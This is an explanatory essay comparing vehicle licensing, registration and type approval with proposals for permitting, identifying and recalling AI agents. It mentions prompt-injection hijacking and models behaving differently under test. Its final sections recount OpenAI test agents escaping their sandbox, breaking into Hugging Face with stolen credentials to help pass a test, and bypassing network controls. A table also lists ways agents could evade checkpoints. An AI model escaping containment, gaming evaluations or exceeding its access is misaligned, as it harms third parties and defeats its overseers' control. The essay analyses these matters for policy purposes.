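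None of these four permissions shows whether an agent's principal agreed to a particular act, just as a driving licence doesn't entitle its holder to take a neighbour's car.

### An agent's authority to act for someone

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose a way for a user to give an agent limited authority that other businesses can check. They build it from OAuth and OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that many websites use to let people log in with an account from another site.

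Suppose the traveller who wanted a hotel in Lisbon also needs a flight. The traveller could paste card details into the chat and tell the agent to spend no more than £200. South and colleagues warn that staying within the budget would then depend on the agent behaving reliably and nobody tricking it. Their design would handle the purchase roughly as follows.

1. The traveller logs in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for people's accounts, and receives an ID token, a signed statement of who they are.
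2. The traveller registers the agent with the same provider. The agent gets its own token, with a unique identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities and limits.
3. The traveller signs a third token, the delegation token, which refers to the other two. It allows the agent to buy one flight to Lisbon from a named booking service, for up to £200, until Friday evening.
4. The agent presents the tokens to the booking service, which already holds the traveller's card details.
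5. The booking service checks the signatures, the expiry time, the spending limit and whether the traveller has revoked the token. If everything is in order, it charges the card.

If hidden text on a web page leads the agent to request a £900 seat, the booking service refuses because the limit is in the signed token, which the agent can't change. If the traveller falls ill on Wednesday, they can revoke the token without changing a password or cancelling a card. A booking service that doesn't check for revocation would still accept the token until it expires on Friday.

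A spending limit also works only if someone tracks the total spent. If the token were valid with any airline, the agent could buy a £190 ticket from each of five airlines, and each would see a purchase within the limit. Restricting the token to one booking service avoids this.

South and colleagues would include an agent's abilities as well as its permissions. In one of their examples, a doctor's text-only agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as able to use everything in a patient's file, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent ignores the video, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard caveat. If the portal had received information about the agent's limitation, it could have prompted a person to review the video.

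Most permissions are harder to write down than a spending limit such as "£200 until Friday". South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as drafting a financial report, from limits on resources, such as which folders the agent may open. Plain language is convenient for both, but a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things to different readers. South and colleagues therefore recommend starting from precise rules about resources, because ordinary software can enforce a list of forbidden folders even if someone has tricked the agent. A language model could translate the user's wishes into such rules for the user to check, though South and colleagues leave testing the accuracy of these translations to later work. They also warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users who see too many approval requests grant them without reading them.

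Existing standards support the design less well when one agent passes work to another. Ordinary OAuth is designed for cases where a person consents on the spot and authority passes only once, from a user to a program. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain of agents trace the authority back to the person who first granted it. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes an extension that would represent such chains. The purchasing firm could then give its agent a £1,000 limit, and the agent could give each helper a £100 limit. A supplier that checked the chain would have turned down the order for 4,000 chairs.

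A delegation token records that the traveller agreed to the purchase. It doesn't certify that the agent is competent, so a badly made agent with a valid token can still buy a ticket for the wrong week.

### A separate number for approved software

Authorities that granted type approval used to assume that a car would leave the factory in its final form. Manufacturers now send software updates to cars already on the road, and some updates change the steering or brakes that an authority approved.

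*UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), deals with this problem. UNECE writes vehicle rules that many countries adopt, and a car's overall approval depends on dozens of them. Under Regulation 156, the software that matters for each rule can have its own number, the RxSWIN (Rx Software Identification Number). The x stands for the rule, so the number for steering, which Regulation 79 covers, is R79SWIN. Under the definition reproduced in Glama's *UN R156*, the manufacturer defines the number.

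Suppose a manufacturer wants to change how firmly its cars hold their lane.

1. The manufacturer works out whether the update affects an approval. It must consider whether the approved documents need changing, whether the old test results no longer cover the car, and whether any altered function affects the approval.
2. If the answer to all three is no, the manufacturer can release the update, and the RxSWIN stays the same.
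3. If the approval is affected, the manufacturer applies to extend it or get a new one, and the RxSWIN changes.
4. In both cases the manufacturer records the purpose of the update, the systems it may affect, whether it sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed its tests.

The RxSWIN therefore changes with the approval, not with every software version. A car could keep the same number through ten bug fixes and then get a new one after a single change to the steering. An inspector who finds an unexpected number knows that the car is running software outside its recorded approval, without needing to understand the software. The EU's rule for medical software instead gives every version a new identifier of some kind, which makes faults easier to trace but shows less directly whether an approval still applies.

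The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), Britain's approval authority, describes its supervision of these updates as audit-based. According to its *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the manufacturer submits its management system for assessment and VCA staff interview the people involved. The resulting certificate is valid for at most three years. In the EU, the regulation has applied since 7 July 2026 to every new complete car whose manufacturer changes approved characteristics through updates after registration.

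The authority approves a method of judging updates and then trusts the manufacturer to use it. This lets small fixes go out quickly, but a manufacturer that wrongly thinks an update is minor won't ask for approval. OpenAI misjudged an update in a similar way in April 2025, when it expected a change to GPT-4o to be subtle and the change made the model sycophantic.

The RxSWIN rules are changing. The original text allowed manufacturers to declare software versions to the authority if the car didn't hold RxSWINs. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) would revise the provisions. According to a later note there, the amended version requires a manufacturer to assign an RxSWIN for every approval it assesses during an update, unless it plans no updates for that system.

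### The Automated Vehicles Act

A self-driving car does not fit the older division of permissions, because the vehicle now has the skill that a driving test examines. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) provides for separate approvals of the vehicle, the company answerable for its driving, and the company that oversees its journeys. All three are in addition to ordinary type approval.

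The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally in stated places and circumstances, such as on motorways in good weather. Every authorisation must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to that standard. If nobody in the car needs to be ready to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with any problems. A company must be reputable, financially sound and competent to fill either role, and may fill both.

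The first company resembles an AI developer and the second a deployer. Under the Act, an authorisation can cover a whole type of vehicle only if the assessment applies equally to every vehicle of that type. This condition would be hard to meet for AI, because the same model might summarise emails in one system and approve refunds in another, and an assessment of the first would not apply equally to the second. A similar AI law would have to approve each kind of use, or approve models and deployed systems separately.

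The transport secretary can suspend an authorisation while officials investigate a suspected breach. A single traffic infraction is enough to justify withdrawing it without the company's consent. Such broad powers make sense for software, since a fault in one car probably exists in every car running the same version. An authorisation takes effect only when it enters a public register, so in this case the register and the permission are hard to separate.

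Most of this is not yet in force. The government's guidance, *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*, sets 2027 as the date for implementing the Act.

| Part of the scheme | Who is answerable | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation of the vehicle | The authorised self-driving entity | Planned for 2027 |
| Operator licence | The company overseeing journeys | Planned for 2027 |
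| Passenger-service permit | The company running a taxi-like or bus-like service | In force since 15 May 2026 |
| Ban on calling other cars "self-driving" in marketing | Whoever markets them | Starts on 7 January 2027 |

The dates for the last two come from Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, another provision already in force extends the legal meaning of "vehicle part" to include software, and "fitting" to include installing it.

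The transport secretary can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. A consultation on ten draft principles closed in September 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). One draft principle is that a vehicle should drive itself only within the limits its makers designed it for. The Department for Transport also asked companies and the public when a change to a car's software should require a new authorisation, but as of July it had not published its response.

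In London, where the new permits have been slow to arrive, companies have started operating under existing licences. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in self-driving cars there on 3 September, before anyone in the city had completed even the first stage of the new permit process. According to Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, they used ordinary private hire licences, so a licensed driver sits in every car and remains legally responsible for it.

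The government grants the passenger-service permit, but Transport for London must also consent. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) notes that Transport for London had set no date for publishing its guidance. The Assembly's transport committee wants Transport for London to grant the permits itself, and doubts that safety results from American cities will necessarily hold in London.

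### Permits for AI in Europe and China

The EU's AI Act comes closest to type approval for AI. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's rules, such as those on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including sorting job applications, the provider does this itself. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, and its certificates for listed systems last up to four years. These rules will apply to the listed uses from December 2027.

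A certified system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the rules or alters the system's intended purpose. Another company that makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. A recruitment firm that turned a chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants would have to assess the tool, even if the firm had not trained the model.

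General-purpose models such as GPT and Claude do not need the EU's permission before release. Developers of the largest models must notify the European Commission, evaluate risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can later order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

China checks many generative AI services before the public can use them. Since August 2023, those that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. This is officially called filing, but in practice it is a permit, because a service can't lawfully open to the public until the administration accepts the filing. Much of the assessment concerns political content. Under guidance from 2024, providers had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and their services had to give acceptable answers to at least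 90 percent of a sample.

In China, a company that builds an app on a model that already has a filing can usually complete a simpler registration with a local office. The company must display the model's name and filing number. This is like selling a van with an approved engine, except that the app's own instructions and tools get less scrutiny than the van would. The provider must repeat its own safety assessment after an important update, but it decides which updates are important.

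### Can a permit keep up with weekly updates?

The main objection to permits for AI is that they suit products that don't change. If a developer changes its system every week and an official review takes eight weeks, either users wait that long for each improvement or the permit describes a version that nobody runs any more. Delay can also be dangerous. A developer that learns how hidden text can hijack its agents should not have to leave them exposed while officials review the fix.

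American medical device law partly addresses the problem of approving a product that will later change. In December 2022 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clear authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and the risks they bring. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

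Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new makes of scanner, provided the new version still finds at least 90 percent of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. A version that meets this threshold could go to hospitals the same day. Using the software on children would be outside the plan and need a separate application.

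Under the EU's AI Act, changes to a learning system don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in the original assessment. Under UN Regulation 156, regulators similarly approve the manufacturer's procedure for judging updates.

This reply works well when people can describe a bad update in advance. A bad update to the stroke software would miss strokes or raise too many false alarms. A general assistant, however, can go wrong in ways nobody thought to measure. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, so a plan based on those evaluations would have allowed it. A better plan would also have required OpenAI to watch for specific warning signs after the release and restore the old version if they appeared.

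Small changes can add up as well. If a plan allowed each weekly update to be half a percentage point less accurate than the last, accuracy could fall by 26 points in a year. The plan should therefore require every version to be compared with the one the authority originally approved.

AI systems are easier to retest than cars. Each crash test destroys a car, but a developer can run thousands of test questions on every new version overnight, and a regulator could add secret questions. Models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so even systems with good results would need to be watched in use. Still, the objection is much stronger against a permit that requires officials to read a file before each update than against one that sets limits and checks afterwards whether the developer kept to them. *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles summary of responses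 and next steps* reports that some respondents commenting on Britain's safety principles wanted a mixture, with the principles also covering software updates and a fresh authorisation after major changes.

### Proposals to license frontier developers

The most ambitious proposals concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged a Senate committee in May 2023 to create an agency that would license them. That September, senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that developers register with an independent oversight body. Blumenthal hoped licensing rules would pass by the end of the year, according to Techyes' *Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year’s end*, but Congress passed none.

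The same two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the autumn of 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers using more than a set amount of computing power would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release or face steep daily fines.

More proposals appeared in 2026. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a July House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. This power is closer to a police officer's power to stop a car than to a licence. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would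 let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

The Ban Superintelligence Act goes further than vehicle rules, which require a carmaker to get permission to sell a car for use on the road but not to design one. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban AI far beyond human ability and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Laboratories would need the department's permission to work on "advanced" AI, a term the department could redefine as the technology improves. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years.

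By early December, three other bills had become the main candidates in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests the model | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before each release of an advanced model |
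| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Results that meet government safety standards, even for use within the company |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | An evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |

Of the three bills, only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing regime, and it attaches the licence to the model, as vehicle type approval does. Hashim and colleagues think this bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, partly because it would let officials limit how fast a company's models improve. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect, during which a developer making weekly updates could change its system 78 times.

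None of these bills is law, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Some states have moved faster. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules for frontier developers, mainly on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Do licences protect large firms?

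Critics of licensing argue that it would shield the biggest developers from competition. Most of the cost of getting a licence is fixed. If tests and paperwork cost £5 million for each model, they would add 0.5% to the cost of a £1 billion model, but would take a quarter of the money of a start-up with £20 million before it earned anything. Large firms can also afford to help write the rules, and an agency that depends on their expertise may come to treat their existing practices as the standard for safety.

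The critics can point out that large firms have asked for regulation. Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, wrote in September that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring" for regulation, and he welcomed this as support for legislation (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). But a company might ask for rules because it fears its own products, wants to burden its rivals, or both, so its support is weak evidence of whether the rules are good.

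A common reply is that only the most powerful models need a licence. The 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal bill set a computing-power threshold, and a start-up below it would have no obligations. But as algorithms improve, a fixed threshold would gradually exempt dangerous models, and if officials kept lowering it, the rules would cover small firms again. The Ban Superintelligence Act instead gives a department wide power to define "advanced" AI, which avoids outdated thresholds but makes it harder for a company to know whether it will need a permit next year.

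Another reply is to match the burden to the scale of use, as vehicle rules do. Small carmakers have their own approval route because few people will drive their cars. The Department for Transport suggests similar flexibility for self-driving companies, which might prove their financial standing with an overdraft or an insurance policy instead of cash reserves. An AI regulator could let a new developer serve 10,000 users after basic tests and require the full set before it served a million. The regulator could also pay for the tests, which would remove most of the start-up's £5 million bill.

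A limit on the number of users works only while the developer controls access to the model. Once the weights are published, a small release can quickly become a very large one. A regulator that withdraws permission faces the same problem, because a company can switch off a model it runs itself but not the copies other people have made of its published weights. A law requiring every licensed developer to be able to shut down its models would therefore rule out open releases, even by small developers, and favour companies that keep their weights private. Lawmakers who want to keep open releases would have to rely mainly on testing before publication, since they could not count on recalling the model afterwards.

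## Who may look up the records, and what happens to systems without them

A permit or a register entry helps only people who can consult it. In Britain, anyone who sees a car's number plate can enter it on a government website to check whether the car is taxed and has a valid MOT. The same register holds the keeper's name and address, but DVLA releases those only to people with a good reason to ask.

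### Who can find out a keeper's name

The police and local authorities can get keeper details for their work. Everyone else must show "reasonable cause" under a 2002 regulation, and DVLA doesn't need the keeper's consent to release the details. DVLA (2022) says in *Release of information from DVLA's registers* that reasonable cause relates to motoring incidents for which a driver or keeper may be liable. For example, an insurer can trace the other driver after a crash, and a petrol station can trace a customer who drove off without paying. Manufacturers can get addresses for recall letters. Private companies pay £2.50 a record, which only covers DVLA's costs, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Parking*.

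Companies that run private car parks made 14.4 million of these requests in the year to March 2025, more than twice as many as six years earlier, according to RAC's *Private parking companies issue a record 14.4m tickets to drivers*. STV News' *Drivers handed 48,000 parking tickets every day by private firms* reports 13.1 million tickets from April to December 2025, 19 percent more than in the same months of 2024. In 2018–19, when parking companies made 6.8 million requests, DVLA gave third parties of all kinds 23.2 million sets of keeper data, according to RAC Foundation's *DVLA hands over details of 23 million vehicle owners* (2019). The other recipients included councils, toll road operators, bailiffs and private investigators.

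DVLA puts companies that want an electronic link through a six-month probation, and parking companies must belong to a trade association with an enforceable code of practice. Anyone who obtains the data under false pretences, or uses it for another purpose, commits an offence. DVLA also publishes a list of the organisations that receive its data and updates the number of enquiries every quarter (DVLA, 2013).

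These safeguards have not made the whole industry comply. RAC's *Government audit identifies issues with more than half of private parking firms* reports that a government audit found issues with how more than half of the firms used DVLA data, though "issues" could range from poor paperwork to real misuse. In October 2026 ministers laid a new parking code before Parliament. Operators that break it risk losing access to the register, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *PM puts the brakes on rip-off parking charges and car scams* (2026). This is a serious threat because they can't send out bills without keepers' addresses.

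The United States restricted access to motor vehicle records after a murder. In 1989 a stalker used a private investigator to get the actress Rebecca Schaeffer's address from California's records, then killed her at her home. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act, which Congress passed in 1994, bars state motor vehicle departments from releasing personal information except for listed uses, and people whose data a state wrongly releases can sue, as EPIC's *The Drivers Privacy Protection Act (DPPA)* explains. Marketers need the driver's permission. The Act, whose text is on govinfo, requires states to disclose data for vehicle safety, theft and recalls. Photographs, social security numbers and medical information have stronger protection, according to the State of Maryland's *Federal Driver's Privacy Protection Act (DPPA)*. Each state answers its own requests, and there seems to be no national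 count to compare with DVLA's.

Many vehicle checks don't require the keeper's name. DVLA supplies history-check companies with registration numbers, VINs and models in bulk, without names or addresses, and buyers use these companies' reports to avoid stolen and written-off cars.

### How cameras turn a number into a movement record

A number plate reveals little to someone who sees it once, but a plate-reading camera stores the number with the time and place. In a private car park, one camera records each car going in and another records it coming out, including the cars of drivers who pay and leave on time. If a driver overstays, the car park company buys the keeper's details and must send a notice within 14 days if it wants to hold the keeper liable.

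Many cameras together can produce a day-by-day record of someone's movements. If a car spends every night on one street and every Tuesday afternoon outside a cancer clinic, an observer may not need the register to work out whose it is or why it goes there.

In May 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, had searched a network of more than 83,000 license plate cameras for a woman who had had an abortion. The network, run by Flock Safety, included cameras in states where abortion is legal. The sheriff said the woman's family feared for her safety. Later that year, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, published records showing that deputies had opened a death investigation and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her.

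Restricting access to keeper data would not have protected her, because the deputies already knew her name and wanted to know where she was. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act governs what states release from their own records and does little about sightings that cameras collect on the street.

An agent that showed the same identifier everywhere would leave a similar trail, with every website it visited acting as a camera.

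### A different identifier for each business

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose a way to avoid this trail. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Dan Hendrycks and Leo Wu work at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Their design came from a workshop in August 2026 with 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. It might work as follows for the traveller who wants a flight and a hotel in Lisbon.

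1. The traveller registers the agent with a third-party registry, which records the traveller as its principal.
2. The agent shows the airline one identifier and the hotel another. Only the registry can tell that both belong to the same agent.
3. The hotel decides how much to check. It can ignore the identifier, ask the registry only whether it exists, or ask for parts of the "agent profile", if the agent allows this.
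4. A neutral third party holds the sensitive data in escrow. If the agent causes harm, the third party releases some or all of the data through a legal process.

The profile would list the models the agent uses, the tests run on them and the company that provides the agent. It would also name the principal and state what the agent may do and who approved it. Some profiles might include the agent's purpose.

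Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a number plate, which means little by itself but lets others trace the person responsible. Their design protects privacy better than a plate, which is the same for everyone who sees it. The airline and the hotel can't combine their records by matching identifiers, and a thief who steals the hotel's database can't use its identifiers to follow the traveller elsewhere.

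The checks would become stricter as the stakes rise. People can pay cash without showing identification but need it to open a bank account. An AI agent could likewise read a timetable anonymously but would have to provide more information to open an account, rent AI chips or order biological material. Hadfield and colleagues think companies could start with existing and proposed standards, without a new law or government body.

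The design doesn't protect other information that the agent gives out. If the traveller uses the same email address and payment card for both bookings, the two businesses can match those instead. A detailed profile could also identify the traveller, because few agents will have the same unusual model, the same spending limit and the purpose "attend a medical conference in Lisbon".

The registry itself would know the most, because it links all the identifiers. If every business asked it to confirm them, it would also learn where the agent goes and when. Escrow would split some of this information between two organisations, but a court could order both to hand over their data, and hackers could break into both. The registry could instead give the agent a signed statement, valid for a day, that businesses could check without contacting the registry. The registry would then learn less, but an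 agent whose registration it cancelled in the morning could keep using the statement until night.

The proposal also leaves open how much evidence someone needs to get the principal's name. Hadfield and colleagues expect businesses to send requests to the registry "as necessary", but would keep sensitive data in escrow until a legal process requires its release. If a court had to approve every request, someone who had lost £300 would probably give up. If £2.50 and a plausible reason were enough, the registry might soon be answering millions of requests a year, as DVLA does. As a compromise, the registry could forward the complaint to the principal and release the name only if the principal doesn't reply.

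Separate identifiers also make it harder for businesses to warn one another about a hijacked agent. The registry could solve this by suspending all the agent's identifiers at once, but this would give the registry the power to cut someone's agent off from every business that requires an identifier.

### Mass surveillance and exclusion

Critics of agent IDs worry about that power. Some argue that an ID provider can't certify an agent as safe without knowing its instructions, memory and current task. For a personal agent, these may include the user's illnesses, travel plans and relationships. Airlines, doctors and banks each hold some of this information today, but the ID provider would hold all of it. In an authoritarian country, the provider would probably be the government or a company that obeys it.

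These critics would require IDs only for agents that belong to businesses and governments. They would treat personal agents as private and release their users' data only on a court order.

The argument is strong against an ID that certifies safety and weaker against one that only names a principal. In Hadfield and colleagues' design, the registry can link an agent to a person without reading the agent's memory. But a government could learn who uses agents from even a short register, and officials could later require more details in the profile.

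Promises about who will see the data can also fail. Chan and colleagues point out that a company that learns a user's identity can pass it on, deliberately or not. A data breach could make IDs public, and a government could obtain them through a legal investigation. An investigator would want the records kept for years after an agent stops running, which would give thieves longer to steal them.

If all personal agents were exempt from needing an ID, a fraudster could run 10,000 agents and call them all personal. Rules based on what an agent is trying to do seem safer than rules based on who owns it. A personal agent could then search for a therapist without an ID but would need one to open a bank account.

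Identification can also shut people out. Flanagan notes that an agent that compares prices and pays without seeing an advertisement threatens some companies' business models. An identifier would let those companies recognize agents and slow them down or turn them away. She gives the example of a person who needs an agent's help with websites because of a disability. That person couldn't use a site that refuses agents.

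Hadfield and colleagues warn that people without agents may suffer too, because they may have to keep proving they are human. Chan and colleagues suggest letting agents skip those tests if they show an ID. They would let services limit the number of requests from systems without IDs, but think such systems should still get access. Most websites could allow this, but a bank that must identify its customers couldn't.

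### How many drivers evade the rules

Vehicle registration works because most drivers comply. In 2023 about 1.3 percent of vehicles in British traffic were untaxed, according to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle excise duty evasion statistics* (2023). The department estimated that 498,000 vehicles were untaxed in total, or 1.2 percent of those in active use.

This rate depends on how the system works. It rose from 0.6 percent in 2013 to 1.4 percent in 2015, and the Department for Transport's *Vehicle excise duty evasion statistics* for 2015 attributes most of the increase to changes in October 2014. Drivers no longer had to display a paper disc in the windscreen to prove they had paid, and tax no longer passed to a car's buyer. Many of the new evaders may not have realised they had to pay.

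The 2023 rate is still the latest because the Department for Transport has postponed the next survey, according to its *Vehicles statistics*. The department no longer estimates how much money is lost to evasion, because tax rates have become too complicated for its old method. The National Audit Office has urged the department and DVLA to find a better one. DVLA collected £113 million in fines and penalties in 2025–26, compared with £9 billion in vehicle tax, according to the National Audit Office.

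The survey covers tax but not insurance, and it gives no rate for false plates. It would tend to count a car with a plate copied from a taxed car as taxed. The true share of vehicles that avoid the system is therefore probably higher than 1.3 percent.

Enforcement is much weaker when the keeper is in another country's register. Westminster council in London issued 13,423 tickets to vehicles from the United Arab Emirates between 2018 and 2022, and roughly 1 percent were settled (Turner, 2026, *Westminster Council Issues 13,423 Traffic Ticket Notices to UAE Vehicles*). Officers could read the plates as easily as British ones, but the council couldn't easily make the keepers pay.

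### Checkpoints for agents

Police can stop a car, and a council can clamp it or tow it away. Nobody can do this to an agent, but the companies that supply what it needs could act as checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | What the agent needs | What the company can do | How an agent could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or payment firm | A way to pay | Ask for the principal, limit spending or freeze the account | Use cryptocurrency or a willing person's account |
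| Telephone company | A number for calls and texts | Block calls or cancel the number | Use an internet messaging service |
| Website | Pages and user accounts | Slow down or refuse requests without an ID | Imitate a person using a browser |
| Cloud provider | Computers to run on | Identify the customer and shut down the machine | Run on a private or hijacked computer |

Hadfield and colleagues concentrate on payments, and suggest limiting agents' transactions and agreeing on procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. They note that rules that are too strict could drive agents to cryptocurrencies, where nobody has to prove who they are or can reverse a payment. Developers could train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human tells them to use it. This would help with responsible companies' models, but a criminal with a copy of the weights could retrain the model to accept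 it.

Telephone networks set a precedent for checking the supplier instead of every user. American phone companies must refuse calls that come directly from a provider missing from a federal anti-robocall database. A provider that lets fraudsters make millions of calls can therefore lose its place in the database and its connection to other networks. Similarly, a website could accept agents only from deployers that deal with complaints.

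Companies may adopt such checks without a law. Chan and colleagues point out that HTTPS became normal on websites without a central authority to enforce it, because browsers, search engines and campaigners pushed for it. But the checks need a consistent way to identify agents. Doug Cossa, the American intelligence community's chief information officer, said in August that the US government had no unified system across agencies for identifying its own agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). His office planned to start testing tools in the autumn.

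An agent with no ID could still read public websites and send emails. Banks and cloud companies could turn it away, but only if they require IDs from everyone who might be an agent. It could also avoid a cloud company's ID check by breaking into a computer instead of renting one.

It is harder to stop someone from using a stolen or borrowed ID, because digital signatures don't help once that person has the owner's private key. Criminals already pay people to let stolen money pass through their bank accounts, and they could pay people to register agents in the same way. Holding the registered person liable would deter some people from lending their IDs, though not those who have no money or have left the country. A registry could limit the damage by capping how much each person's agents may spend in total.

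An agent could also get a valid ID from a country that doesn't check who the agent's principal is. Businesses would then have to decide which registries to trust, as browser makers do with the authorities that issue website certificates. In 2011 browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, after intruders used its systems to issue false certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks. Browser makers could act quickly because a few companies made the software that almost everyone used. Thousands of shops and banks would find it harder to agree, and refusing a whole country's registry would also shut out its honest users.

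Westminster's unpaid tickets suggest that businesses shouldn't rely on collecting money from a foreign principal afterwards. A hotel could ask an agent from an unfamiliar registry to pay in advance, and a cloud company could ask for a deposit. That would deal with unpaid bills, but it wouldn't stop an agent from using rented computers to attack someone else.

### Tracing the agents that broke into Hugging Face

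An attack in July 2026 shows how people trace agents when none of these checkpoints works. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. They were looking for material that would help them pass the test.

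The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| July | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents run commands on its systems and take credentials and private data | The tests continue |
| 16 | The company discloses the attack, having reported it to law enforcement | |
| 17 | | Staff contact Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
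| 19 | | A monitoring tool detects unusual activity, which nobody yet links to the attack |
| 20 | Staff confirm that they had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Investigators find Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored |
| 21 | | The company announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face had a log of what the attackers had done, with more than 17,000 events from a swarm of short-lived programs. But the company could not tell from the log which model was behind them, or even whether it was a commercial model or a downloaded one. The agents had no identifiers of their own. They logged in with credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online, so the accounts they used belonged to innocent users.

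At least one name was also misleading. The agents had used an outside program labelled CyberGym, the name of a cybersecurity test, as a base for part of the attack. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an unknown third party had put the program online under that name, and on 30 July Hugging Face had to correct its account of third parties' roles.

Hugging Face also had no register to look up the keeper in. It identified the keeper only because OpenAI found suspicious files on its own systems and got in touch. The two companies then compared their records and found three matches: the stolen credentials, an account at another company where the agents had stored files, and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Police investigating a cloned car compare records in a similar way, but they can start from a register.

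Several things delayed the discovery. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to a hacking test, but the response team on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that someone had taken control of an internal service that supplied software to the agents. They took it offline, but the people leading the response did not realise that agents had been using it to exchange messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, the day before agents got out again. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

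OpenAI had also given many test runs the same credential for that service. A login with it showed that some agent had connected, but not which one. Staff stopped giving it to new test runs in early July. A separate credential for each run would have been a simple form of instance identifier and would have required no new international standard.

Hugging Face had a smaller setback when its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The staff switched to an open model on their own computers and still finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, so the filters probably added little to the delay.

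No outsider could have withdrawn permission. OpenAI itself had set the limits of the test, and Hugging Face couldn't see them. A law that required approval only before a model's release would not have covered the research model, which did most of the damage and was never meant for release. The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act comes closer to covering such a model because it would apply standards to models used inside a company.

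An ID scheme for agents would probably not have given Hugging Face the answer directly, because an agent that breaks into a computer has no reason to show its ID. OpenAI's network could have signed every outgoing request, whether or not the agents cooperated. But these agents reached the internet by bypassing the network's controls, and they might have bypassed the signing too.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI announced its role five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. That is quick for a serious attack, and it happened only because the responsible company had good monitoring and was willing to come forward. If a criminal had run the same agents on hijacked computers, Hugging Face would have had only a list of other people's accounts.

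### Recalling a faulty agent

After the attack, OpenAI had to withdraw the research model, which was a recall within a single company. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on that family of models. Two days later, OpenAI stopped training and running the model and others derived from it. On 29 July, staff found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had seen little use. They had overlooked it for six days, even though OpenAI had never released the model.

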